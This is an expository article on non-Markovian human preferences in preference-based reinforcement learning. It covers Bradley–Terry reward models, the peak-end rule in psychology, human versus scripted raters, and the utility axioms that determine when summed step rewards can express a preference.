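# Non-Markovian human preferences over whole trajectories in reinforcement learning

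## What does it mean for a preference over behaviour to be non-Markovian?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a reward that captures what people want, so researchers show people samples of the agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward to the answers. This is called preference-based reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used to train today's large language models grew out of it. Most versions assume that each moment of behaviour has a worth that depends only on the situation and action at that moment, and that people judge a longer stretch as if they were adding up the worth of its moments. A preference is non-Markovian when the worth of a moment also depends on earlier events that the description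 of the present situation leaves out.

### States, trajectories and policies

Reinforcement learning is usually formalised as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The process is named after the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, the probability of each next state does not depend on anything earlier. The reward is restricted in the same way, since R depends only on the current state and action. We call this a step reward.

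A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent, and a segment is a continuous stretch of it. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, discounted if γ is below 1. The same sum over a segment is the segment's partial return.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a memoryless policy looks only at the current state. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a separate function for each step, with an input that grows as the run goes on. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) restates the classical result that in an ordinary Markov decision process with discounting and no time limit, some fixed, deterministic function from states to actions is always optimal, so using the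 history gives no advantage. In a world of ten states, a table for such a function needs ten entries, whereas a table covering every sequence of twenty states would need 10²⁰. Much of the appeal of step rewards comes from this reduction in size and has little to do with psychology.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. Their system maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, which predicts a reward for each observation and action. Three processes run side by side:

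1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments from these trajectories and shows them to a rater as video clips of one to two seconds. The rater picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two defy comparison, in which case the pair drops out.
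3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far, and the policy then trains on the updated rewards.

The method takes little human time. With 700 comparisons, agents on simulated robotics tasks nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which were given in less than an hour.

The rater's verdict concerns a whole clip, but the policy needs a number at every step. The bridge between them is the preference model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one segment to another. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R₁ and R₂ for the partial returns of the two segments under the current reward model. Then

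P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the step rewards in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 2. The exponentials of these sums are about 20.1 and 7.4, and dividing 20.1 by their total, 27.5, gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first clip. This probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

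Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual answer. If the rater chose the first clip, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the second, it is 1.31, and the reward model gets a correspondingly harder push to raise the second clip's rewards and lower the first's. Since the steps enter the formula only through their sum, the push on the predicted reward is the same size for every step of a clip, whether the rater cared about that step or not. (In practice Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which turns the 73% into 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.)

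*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) points out that this use of the sum assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. Christiano and colleagues themselves noted in a footnote that an undiscounted sum treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip.

The Bradley–Terry formula requires neither assumption. It needs one score per item, which can be any trajectory utility, meaning any single number for a whole trajectory, however a person arrives at it. Writing that number as a sum of step rewards introduces the additivity assumption. People do this mostly because the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at each step.

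For Atari games, the 2017 paper's reward model took the four most recent observations as input, and the paper suggested using a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward, for rewards that depend on the whole sequence. Its instructions, however, told people comparing Atari clips to judge only what they saw, and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation or how many lives it had left. The clips were also so short that they contained little history for a rater to react to.

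### The shelf example

For example, a robot receives an item from shelf A or shelf B, chosen at random. It carries the item through a single corridor and then puts it on one of the two shelves. The state records only the robot's position. The rater wants each item returned to the shelf it came from.

| Trajectory | Item comes from | Robot puts it on | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 1 |
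| AB | A | B | 0 |
| BA | B | A | 0 |
| BB | B | B | 1 |

In the corridor, the state is the same whichever shelf the item came from. AA and BA therefore end with the same action in the same state, putting the item on A, but AA scores 1 and BA scores 0. No choice of step rewards reproduces all four scores. A memoryless policy has a single rule for the corridor, so it cannot reliably return the item from both starting points. The Bradley–Terry model still works if it receives the rater's scores directly. AA scores 1 more than BA, so the model again gives a 73% probability that the rater prefers AA.

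The example needs a history-dependent reward. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, define one by making the reward a function of the whole sequence of states so far instead of the latest state, while leaving the transition probabilities unchanged. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give an equivalent formulation that is easier to compute with. A hidden memory h accumulates over the run by some update rule, and the reward at each step is a function R(s, a, h). In the shelf example, h takes the value A or B at the start and keeps it. The reward is 0 until the robot puts the item down, and then 1 if the shelf matches h.

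This form can represent any trajectory utility over runs of limited length, since the reward can be zero at every step until the last and equal the entire utility there. The useful question about a given preference is therefore how much of the past h has to hold.

In the shelf example, the only history that matters is one bit, the shelf of origin. If the state records this bit along with position, the corridor splits into two states. A step reward of 1 for the matching shelf then reproduces the table exactly, and a memoryless policy on the enlarged state earns it every time. Only the description of the state has changed, not the rater's preference or the building, so whether a preference is non-Markovian depends on how the state is defined.

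Thiébaux and colleagues make the same point with a reward for achieving a goal for the first time, where one extra bit records whether the goal has already been achieved. They also mention a care robot that should ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether a pill now is good or bad depends on the time since the last one, which a snapshot of the patient and the pill box doesn't show. Adding that time to the snapshot gives enough information to decide.

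Early and colleagues built test tasks in which the reward depends on information missing from the state. In one, a treasure zone gives a reward only after the agent has visited another zone to pick up a key. In another, the treasure subtracts a point per step for the first 50 steps and adds a point per step afterwards. The state contains only the agent's coordinates, so neither reward is a function of the state. Adding the time step and whether the agent has the key would make both rewards Markovian. The hidden information can also represent something in the human rater, such as a mood set by earlier events, which no extra sensor on the robot would record. Early and colleagues consider this second interpretation more interesting.

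### Feedback, preferences and environments

Writers on this subject use "trajectory-level" and "non-Markovian" to mean several different things, and it is easy to mistake a fact about how raters give feedback for a fact about what they value.

Feedback on whole trajectories does not imply a history-dependent preference. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that receives one score at the end of each run. This setting is useful because a person rating a self-driving car, for example, cannot be expected to score every moment. The paper assumes that the score is the sum of ordinary step rewards. Since the agent knows which states and actions it visited, it can estimate those rewards by least squares. If two visits to x and one to y score 5, while one visit to x and two to y score 4, then x is worth 2 and y is worth 1. With enough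 runs, least squares recovers the whole reward function even when the scores are noisy, and a memoryless policy, which uses only the current state and the step number, remains optimal.

The 2017 instructions to raters contain another example. For a robot arm reaching towards a target, they told raters to rank being near for a while and then far for a while as worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. This is a judgement of the whole clip, but a step reward of minus the squared distance produces the same ranking, since distances of 0 and 2 give a total reward of −4 and distances of 1 and 1 give −2.

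*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) uses nearly the same kind of feedback as Efroni and colleagues, a single grade per run on a scale with several levels. But it makes the opposite assumption, that the reward is a function of the entire trajectory and the best policy may need the history. Only the pattern of grades, not the format of the feedback, could show which assumption holds.

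A policy that needs memory is also weak evidence about the rater's preferences, because the need for memory can come from the objective chosen for the learner. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a setting in which a rater gives each segment a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a thumbs up is 1 / (1 + exp(−R)), where R is the partial return. The agent maximises expected return, so memoryless policies suffice. An earlier formulation maximised the expected probability of a thumbs up, and under that objective the best policy can depend on history even though the step rewards are unchanged. Suppose the last step offers either nothing for certain or a fair gamble on +3 or −3. An agent whose running total is +3 should take the certain option (a 95% chance of approval against 75%), while an agent at −3 should gamble (25%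 against 5%). The rater ranks finished runs by the same sum of rewards in both formulations.

Environments can also depend on history. In the decision processes of Kar and colleagues, both the next observation and the reward may depend on everything that came before. The standard case is partial observability, where the agent sees only part of what determines events. They give the example of a chatbot whose user says "yes", which can't be interpreted without the question. Thiébaux and colleagues, like Early and colleagues, keep the environment Markovian and let only the reward depend on history. The shelf example does the same, because heading for A from the corridor leads to A wherever the item came from.

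In the reverse case, the environment depends on history but the preference does not. For example, the door to shelf B might jam whenever the robot started at A, while the rater cares only that items end up on B. The robot's current position alone no longer predicts its next position, but a plain step reward still captures the preference. Both kinds of history dependence call for some form of memory. An agent can discover the jamming door by trying it, but it can learn that a rater cares about the shelf of origin only from the rater's answers.

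### The usual assumption in 2026

Summed step rewards are still the default. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls the model of Christiano and colleagues the standard formulation and reports that most preference-based methods follow it closely, adding only ways to use fewer comparisons or to improve policy learning. *PrefO2O* (2026), on carrying learned preferences from stored data over to live learning, defines the score of a segment as the sum of its step rewards and uses that sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. So do *UBP2* (2026), a planning method meant to need few comparisons, and *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several expert networks in one reward model. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), on learning from a fixed dataset, describes the same construction as the common one.

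Some reward models keep this assumption even when the data concern properties of whole trajectories. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ask raters why they preferred one robot's route to another, and the possible reasons include a shorter path and smoothness. These are properties of a route more than of an instant, but the model scores a clip by a discounted sum of per-step rewards. Such a sum represents path length well, since each step adds to the length, but it represents smoothness only as far as single transitions reveal it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, learn a representation of each trajectory, which could in principle encode order and context. However, they encode every state–action pair separately and aggregate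 the results over time, an additive design they describe as consistent with earlier work.

A model of preferences can ignore history even if it drops the single reward number. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the reward with a preference margin, a function that measures how strongly one option is preferred to another. The options are still single state–action pairs, so if the state is only the position, putting an item on shelf A from the corridor counts as the same option whichever shelf the item came from.

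## Why do people judge a sequence as a whole?

People's judgments of a sequence can differ from the sum of its step scores for at least three reasons. The task may depend on order, counting or consistency. The rater may see or remember something that the state leaves out. The rater may also judge the whole run by a few memorable moments. A learner that treats these cases alike will get some of them wrong, since returning items to the right shelf is a requirement of the task, while overlooking the first half of a clip is the rater's error.

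### Order, counting and missing information

The rater in the shelf example needs to see the whole sequence even with a perfect memory, because whether an item was returned to its place depends on both where it started and where it ended up. Counting also depends on earlier steps. If a shelf should hold exactly three items, the fourth placement is a mistake even though the movement is identical to the third. A rater may also care about consistency. If the cups can go on any shelf as long as they all end up together, the rater can only tell that they have been split up by comparing placements.

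Early and colleagues give a harder example, a gymnastic or aerobatic display that judges score as a whole. The display consists of several manoeuvres, and a judge can see where one ends and the next begins, but nobody can specify those boundaries exactly. The learner has to work out both what the stages are and what each is worth.

People's ratings can also depend on the whole sequence when the state leaves out information that matters to them. If the robot spills a drink in the corridor, a rater watching the video may want it to stop and clean up, but a state that records only position is the same with or without the spill. The missing information may also be about the rater. Early and colleagues imagine a household assistant that learns from the satisfaction ratings of an owner whose mood and needs vary from day to day. Their formulation covers such cases only if the hidden information,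 such as the owner's mood, responds to events without influencing them. It covers an owner whose annoyance only lowers the ratings, but not one who gets annoyed enough to lock the robot out of the kitchen, because the mood then changes what happens next.

### How people summarise an episode

Psychologists have studied summary verdicts mostly through pain and pleasure. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) compares two models. Under temporal integration, a person adds up how good or bad every moment felt, so the verdict is the area under a curve of feeling against time, which is equivalent to the partial return. Under weighted averaging, the verdict is an average of how the moments felt, with weights that add up to one however long the episode lasts. The peak-end rule is a special case that gives all the weight to the most intense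 moment and the final moment. If people follow this rule, the length of an episode should have little or no effect of its own on their verdict, a pattern called duration neglect.

Suppose one episode is a single painful moment worth −8, and another is the same moment followed by a milder one worth −4. The episodes sum to −8 and −12, so a rater who judges by the sum prefers the short one. A rater who follows the peak-end rule averages the most intense moment and the last one, which gives −8 for the short episode and −6 for the long one. This rater prefers the long episode, even though it contains all the pain of the short one and more.

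Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students each complete two cold-water trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. The experimenters varied which trial came first and which hand was used for each. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the long one.

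The students had also used a dial to report their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the readings were nearly the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34), and they fell by an average of 2.65 during the long trial's extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no relief, 6 chose the short one, which is roughly what the rule predicts when the ending is no better. When the experiment was repeated without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so using the dial had not created the effect.

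On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, so forgetting is a poor explanation for this result. Their judgements of length correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16). Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people had the information but ignored it. If so, showing raters how long a clip lasts may not change their answers.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern among 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy. As Kahneman and colleagues describe the study, patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during procedures lasting 4 to 69 minutes. Discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted patients' overall verdicts well, both straight afterwards and a month later, while duration had no significant effect. The doctor and nurse in the room, who were observing someone else's episode as a person rating a robot does, also judged each patient's total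 discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings. Their judgements followed the worst and final moments too.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients that tested whether the way a colonoscopy ends affects how patients remember it. Doctors extended the procedure for half of them by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short while at the end. These patients remembered the whole procedure as somewhat less unpleasant.

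Fredrickson and Kahneman's own experiment is the closest in this literature to rating video clips of an agent. They showed 32 people plotless films of scenes such as waves on a beach, penguins diving off a glacier or an amputation. Each film had a short version and one about three times as long. Viewers moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment, then marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line. For the pleasant films, the average mark was 50 for the short versions (about 37 seconds) and 53 for the long ones (about 111 seconds), whereas a sum of moments would have roughly tripled. The long version of a film of a puppy playing with a flower scored slightly lower than the short one, because viewers had stopped enjoying it by the end. Across all the films, duration had a small effect, which was explained by changes in moment-to-moment feeling. In a second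 experiment with 96 people, the effect was even smaller among those who had to rank the films from memory.

People judge a sequence largely by its peak and end even when they see it as plain numbers. In a study by Varey and Kahneman, summarised by Kahneman and colleagues, people read a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given at five-minute intervals. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it adds five minutes of discomfort. Peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgements, and duration added only 3%. The readers had the whole series in front of them, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The shortcut therefore seems to lie at least partly in how people form an overall judgement, and better recall would remove only some of it.

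### How far the peak-end rule holds

There is stronger evidence that people don't judge an experience by summing its moments than that they judge it by its peak and end. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from earlier research. Peak-end scores correlated with overall verdicts at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so the peak-end rule accounts for about a third of the variation in verdicts. Duration had essentially no effect. But the simple average of all the moments predicted verdicts about as well as the peak and end did.

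The plain average also explains the cold-water result, because the extra half-minute was milder than what came before and so lowered the average discomfort. A few made-up episodes show where the three ways of scoring give different results.

| Moments in the episode | Sum | Plain average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| −8, −4 | −12 | −6 | −6 |
| −8, 0 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
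| −1, −1, −8 | −10 | −3.3 | −8 |
| −5, −5, −5 | −15 | −5 | −5 |

The difference matters a good deal for reward learning, where the two clips in a pair are usually the same length. Dividing both sums by the same number of steps leaves their order unchanged, so a rater who takes plain averages ranks equal-length clips the same way as a rater who adds. Even the cold-water reversal disappears if the short episode includes a neutral moment after the pain, as in the third row. That episode then scores higher than the one with the added −4 on all three measures. Extra weight on the peak or the end can still change the ranking of equal-length clips. In the last two rows, the episode that ends at −8 has the higher sum and plain average, but the steady −5 episode scores higher under the peak-end rule.

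What counts as an end also depends on what people believe. In an earlier study that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, Fredrickson had pairs of new acquaintances talk for three half-hour sessions. People's feelings during the last session closely matched their verdict on the whole relationship if they thought the acquaintance was now over, but there was no such match if they expected to meet again. A segment cut from the middle of a robot's run stops at an arbitrary point, and it is unclear whether a rater would treat its last frame as an ending.

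Other researchers doubt the peak-end rule or how widely it applies. Tully and Meyvis (2016) argued that endings do not inherently get too much weight. Mah and Bernstein (2019) tried to replicate an earlier study and found little evidence for the rule in either children or adults. They concluded that it has little or no effect on judgements of small, simple positive experiences, a description that would fit many clips of a simulated robot. Kahneman and colleagues had themselves listed exceptions. How fast an experience improves or worsens also affects judgements, its opening moments may sometimes matter most, and people may discount an earlier high point if it raised hopes that the ending disappointed.

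People also care about order when they choose in advance, before they have anything to remember. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), Loewenstein and Prelec asked people about restaurant dinners. Most who preferred French food to Greek would rather have a single French dinner in one month than in two. When offered both dinners, many put the Greek one first. A discounted sum can't produce both answers, because if an earlier date makes a dinner count for more, the better dinner should always come first. These people seem to have wanted the sequence as a whole to improve.

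### What is known about people who rate artificial agents

Very little of this research involves artificial agents. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note that user studies are costly and complicated, so research on learning from human feedback often uses synthetic answers instead. Early and colleagues cite the peak-end rule as a motivation for their method, but all their labels also came from a program rather than from people.

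*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared people's preferences with those of the usual scripted rater, a program that prefers whichever clip has the larger sum of hand-written rewards. The clips showed a simulated two-legged walker that was supposed to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the human label. In the first round, when both kinds of rater labelled the same pairs, the human and scripted labels agreed on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

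Human labels gave better results than scripted labels after that first round. On the walking task, agents trained on human labels reached 87% of the performance of an agent with access to the true reward, compared with 69% for agents trained on scripted labels. The two groups then performed similarly until the tenth and last round of feedback, after which the agents trained on human labels fell behind. On the standing task, they averaged 61% over the rest of training, compared with 96% for agents trained on scripted labels.

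The experiment can't show whether these gaps arise because people, unlike the scripted rater, don't add up rewards. The crowd often declared ties, which the scripted rater never did, so some mismatches reflect weak preferences. People may also have had a different idea of the task, since the "walk" that an agent learned from their answers was really a run, with both feet off the ground at one point. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to guide the agent once its behaviour came close to the target. Growing randomness is unlikely to explain the late shortfall, because raters agreed with one another more as training went on (Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45). The data can't distinguish between a shared bias, a shared misunderstanding and a shared preference for something outside the hand-written reward.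 Metcalf and colleagues did not vary the order of events within a clip, or how much of it a rater had to remember. The Preference Transformer study also found disagreement between human and scripted raters.

How researchers present the clips could also matter. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, note that if a rater watches two clips in turn, the first may anchor their judgment of the second. A static plot shows a whole run at once, but a video unfolds over time, so the peak-end rule could influence how it is judged. For their 62 human raters, they looped the videos side by side with no time limit, hoping to weaken the effect. They did not compare this with a single viewing, so we don't know whether the effect was present or whether their setup reduced it.

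Bewley and Lecue concede that additive scores lack good psychological support. Additive rewards fitted to their raters' answers still worked nearly as well as rewards fitted to scripted answers for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed on a maze and a driving task. Bewley and Lecue blame coincidences in the data, not the raters' memory. In the maze, most runs that reached the top third went on to the goal, so the learned reward covered that whole area and the agent had no reason to go further. They also mention that raters may judge what an agent seems about to do, which would be a different departure from additive scoring.

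The most recent evidence comes from people who interrupted a robot instead of rating it afterwards. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The paper compared two accounts of how people value the robot's behaviour over the time before they interrupt. In the first, steady decline, each time step is worth less than the one before. In the second, peak-and-drop, which is loosely based on the peak-end rule, value rises to a high point and then falls, and the learning method has to estimate where the high point was.

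Steady decline predicted the time left until an interruption better than peak-and-drop, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11. It also inferred the person's goal better, with a divergence from the correct answer of 0.159 against 0.239 (lower is better), although the confidence intervals for the goal results overlap. These results count against one pattern of rise and fall in the moments before someone steps in. They have little bearing on the peak-end rule, which concerns how people weight moments when they look back on a finished episode. People presumably step in when things are getting worse, so almost any theory would predict a decline just beforehand. Peak-and-drop was also harder to apply, since it required locating a hidden peak in every run.

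None of these studies directly tests whether people who compare an agent's trajectories give extra weight to the peak or the end. The argument that they do relies on an analogy with how people judge cold water, colonoscopies and short films. The analogy is reasonable for long videos that raters watch once, but weak for the one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used.

### Which departures should a learner honour?

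A learner should clearly honour some preferences that depend on the whole trajectory. If a person wants items returned to the shelf they came from, a robot that ignores where each item came from has failed at the task. If a rater reacts to a spill that the state omits, the state description is at fault. There is disagreement about whether a learner should also honour judgments that come from how people summarise an episode.

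Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the longer cold-water trial a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one muttered, after comparing the durations, that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to stay in the slowly warming water.

Kahneman and colleagues see a difficulty for medicine. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain whose only benefit is a better memory, yet patients who had been through a procedure both with and without the extra pain would generally choose to repeat the longer version. They leave open which preference should count. Perrett replies in *Preferring more pain to less* (1999) that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma, though they may upset some unreflective assumptions about pain. The restaurant choices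 are harder to dismiss as errors, since people could see the whole plan when they chose and may have enjoyed having something to look forward to.

Relying on remembered peaks can leave someone worse off. Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, model an agent that chooses repeatedly between two options. Its choice probabilities have the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with each option scored by the best payoff the agent has had from it. Suppose one option always pays 5, while the other usually pays 1 and occasionally 8. After a single 8, an agent with a noise level of 1 picks the second option about 95% of the time, however poor its average. Mitsokapas and Harris show that an agent can get stuck with the worse option this way, and that for some payoff distributions a certain amount of randomness helps it escape. Adding the two remembered peaks to the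 state makes the process Markovian again, so a learner can easily represent this kind of memory, but that doesn't settle whether the learner should serve preferences based on it.

Early and colleagues raise the question for an agent that plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings. The agent could spend most of the budget on one spectacular day and a good last evening, or spread it evenly and perhaps get lower ratings. They leave the choice to others, but argue that the reward model has to include the bias either way. Without a model of the bias, an agent can't deliberately exploit it or correct for it.

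Comparisons alone cannot show which part of a rater's judgment is bias. Two raters, Ana and Ben, might both score every trajectory by the average of its peak and end. Ana values a strong finish and would defend that view on reflection. Ben values every moment equally, but only the peak and the end come to mind when he answers. They give the same answers to every pair of trajectories, so any preference model fits them equally well. Their answers depend on a trajectory utility U = V + E, where V is what the rater values and E is the error. Adding any function of the trajectory to V and subtracting it from E leaves U unchanged, so more comparisons can improve the estimate of U but cannot determine how it splits into V and E.

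Telling Ana from Ben requires different evidence. Ben's answers might change if he could replay the clips or score each moment as he watched, while Ana's should stay the same. To test this, one group of raters could watch looping videos like Bewley and Lecue's, and a second group could see each clip only once. A difference between the groups would show only that viewing conditions affect the answers. Someone would still have to decide which conditions produce the answers that a learner should follow.

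## Which preferences over trajectories can a sum of step rewards express?

Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, a claim now called the reward hypothesis. It does not hold unconditionally, because the trajectory utility behind the rater's answers in the shelf example does not split into step rewards. Later work has identified the axioms a preference must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. These axioms also separate preferences that require an agent to have memory from preferences that require no memory but that a plain sum still cannot express.

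### Giving each trajectory a number

A ranking of trajectories from best to worst doesn't show how much better one is than another. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this problem by considering people's preferences between gambles. A lottery, in their sense, gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. They required four things of a person's preferences:

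- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a person who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- **Continuity:** if M lies between L and N in the person's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

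Preferences meet all four axioms exactly when some utility function gives each outcome a number and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so in the shelf example we can set the utility of AA to 1 and the utility of AB to 0. Suppose the robot returns another item from A to A but scratches it. If the rater is indifferent between that run and a lottery with an 80% chance of AA and a 20% chance of AB, the scratched run has a utility of 0.8.

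Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, treat whole trajectories as the outcomes. The four axioms then guarantee that a utility function over trajectories exists, but don't restrict its form. A trajectory's utility need not be related to the utilities of trajectories that share most of its steps, and the best next action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add further axioms, each stricter than the last, and derive the resulting form of utility.

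### Memorylessness

Suppose a rater prefers one of two possible futures that start from the same state, judging them on their own. Under the memorylessness axiom, the rater must also prefer that future after every history that leads to the state. The futures can be definite trajectories or lotteries.

This gives the utility a recursive form. Let t be a single transition (a state, an action and the next state) and let τ be whatever follows it. Then

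u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ),

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive reward multiplier. Stopping immediately has a utility of 0. The rater's preferences now take two numbers per transition to describe, instead of one number per trajectory.

The proof uses the fact that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are unique apart from their zero point and unit. By memorylessness, putting t in front of every future leaves the rater's ranking of lotteries over those futures unchanged. The utilities with and without t in front therefore describe the same preferences, so they can differ only by a shift, r(t), and a positive rescaling, m(t).

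The shelf example violates this axiom because the better placement depends on where the item came from. Any ranking of the two placements that ignores the start is wrong after at least one of the starts. Reward multipliers can't fix this, because multiplying by a positive number never reverses a ranking.

### Additivity

Memorylessness allows the past to change how much a choice matters. The additivity axiom rules this out. It applies when the choice between two futures is only part of a gamble and the rest of the gamble also differs between the options, so the rater has to weigh one difference against the other. Under additivity, replacing the history before those futures with another that leads to the same state must not change which gamble the rater prefers.

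With this axiom, every multiplier equals 1 and the utility is a plain sum of step rewards. To see why, take a future τ whose utility isn't 0. A fair coin toss between τ and stopping is as good as a fair coin toss between stopping and τ, since they are the same gamble. Additivity allows us to put the transition t before τ in the first gamble and before stopping in the second, and the rater must remain indifferent. The two gambles now have equal expected utility only if

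r(t) + m(t) × u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ),

which means that m(t) = 1.

Additivity also gives a quick proof that no step rewards fit the shelf example. Let a and b be the rewards for reaching the corridor from shelf A and shelf B, and let x and y be the rewards for then putting the item on A and on B. If the scores were additive, we would have

AA + BB = (a + x) + (b + y) = (a + y) + (b + x) = AB + BA.

The rater scores AA and BB as 1 and AB and BA as 0, so this equation becomes 2 = 0. Discounting doesn't remove the contradiction, because it multiplies x and y by the same factor on both sides. Other scores also violate the equation if the rater prefers AA to AB and BB to BA, because the left side is then larger.

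The expected sum of step rewards depends only on how often the robot takes each action in each state. Half the items come from each shelf, so a robot that returns every item correctly puts half of them on A and half on B, and so does a robot that puts every item on the wrong shelf. Both earn (a + b + x + y) / 2 on average, so no choice of step rewards ranks the perfect robot above the one that is always wrong.

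Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the same pattern of four trajectories to prove that no step rewards can express some rankings of trajectories. They also show how to check any ranking in a finite environment. Each comparison becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. In the shelf example, preferring AA to AB requires x > y and preferring BB to BA requires y > x, so no rewards satisfy both.

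### An injury that halves the worth of what follows

A preference can be memoryless without being additive. Suppose an agent plans a day out for a tourist, who may get hurt on a morning walk and then goes to a concert or a museum in the afternoon. An injury halves the value of everything that follows. The afternoon state records only that the tourist is back in town, not whether they were hurt.

| Morning | Afternoon | Rater's score |
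|---|---|---|
| Unhurt | Concert | 4 |
| Unhurt | Museum | 2 |
| Injured | Concert | 2 |
| Injured | Museum | 1 |

A sum of step rewards can't produce these scores, because that would require 4 + 1 to equal 2 + 2. The injury lowers the score by 2 points before a concert but only 1 before a museum visit, so no fixed penalty is right for both. The whole table can be reproduced by giving the injury a reward of 0 and having it multiply the reward that follows by 0.5.

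The agent still doesn't need to remember the injury, because the concert is the better choice either way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove this for memoryless preferences in general. When the agent arrives in a state after some history, the utility of the whole run is the utility of the history plus a positive number times the utility of the future. The agent can no longer change the history, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which future is best, even when the futures are uncertain. The best continuation is therefore the same after every history, and a memoryless policy is optimal. (The proof assumes that utilities settle to a definite value in runs that never end.)

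The agent can also plan the morning without memory by working backwards. Suppose a steep path has a view worth 1 point and a one-in-four chance of injury, and the safe path has neither. The afternoon is worth 4 to an unhurt tourist and 2 to an injured one. The steep path is then worth 1 + ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 4.5, more than the safe path's 4.

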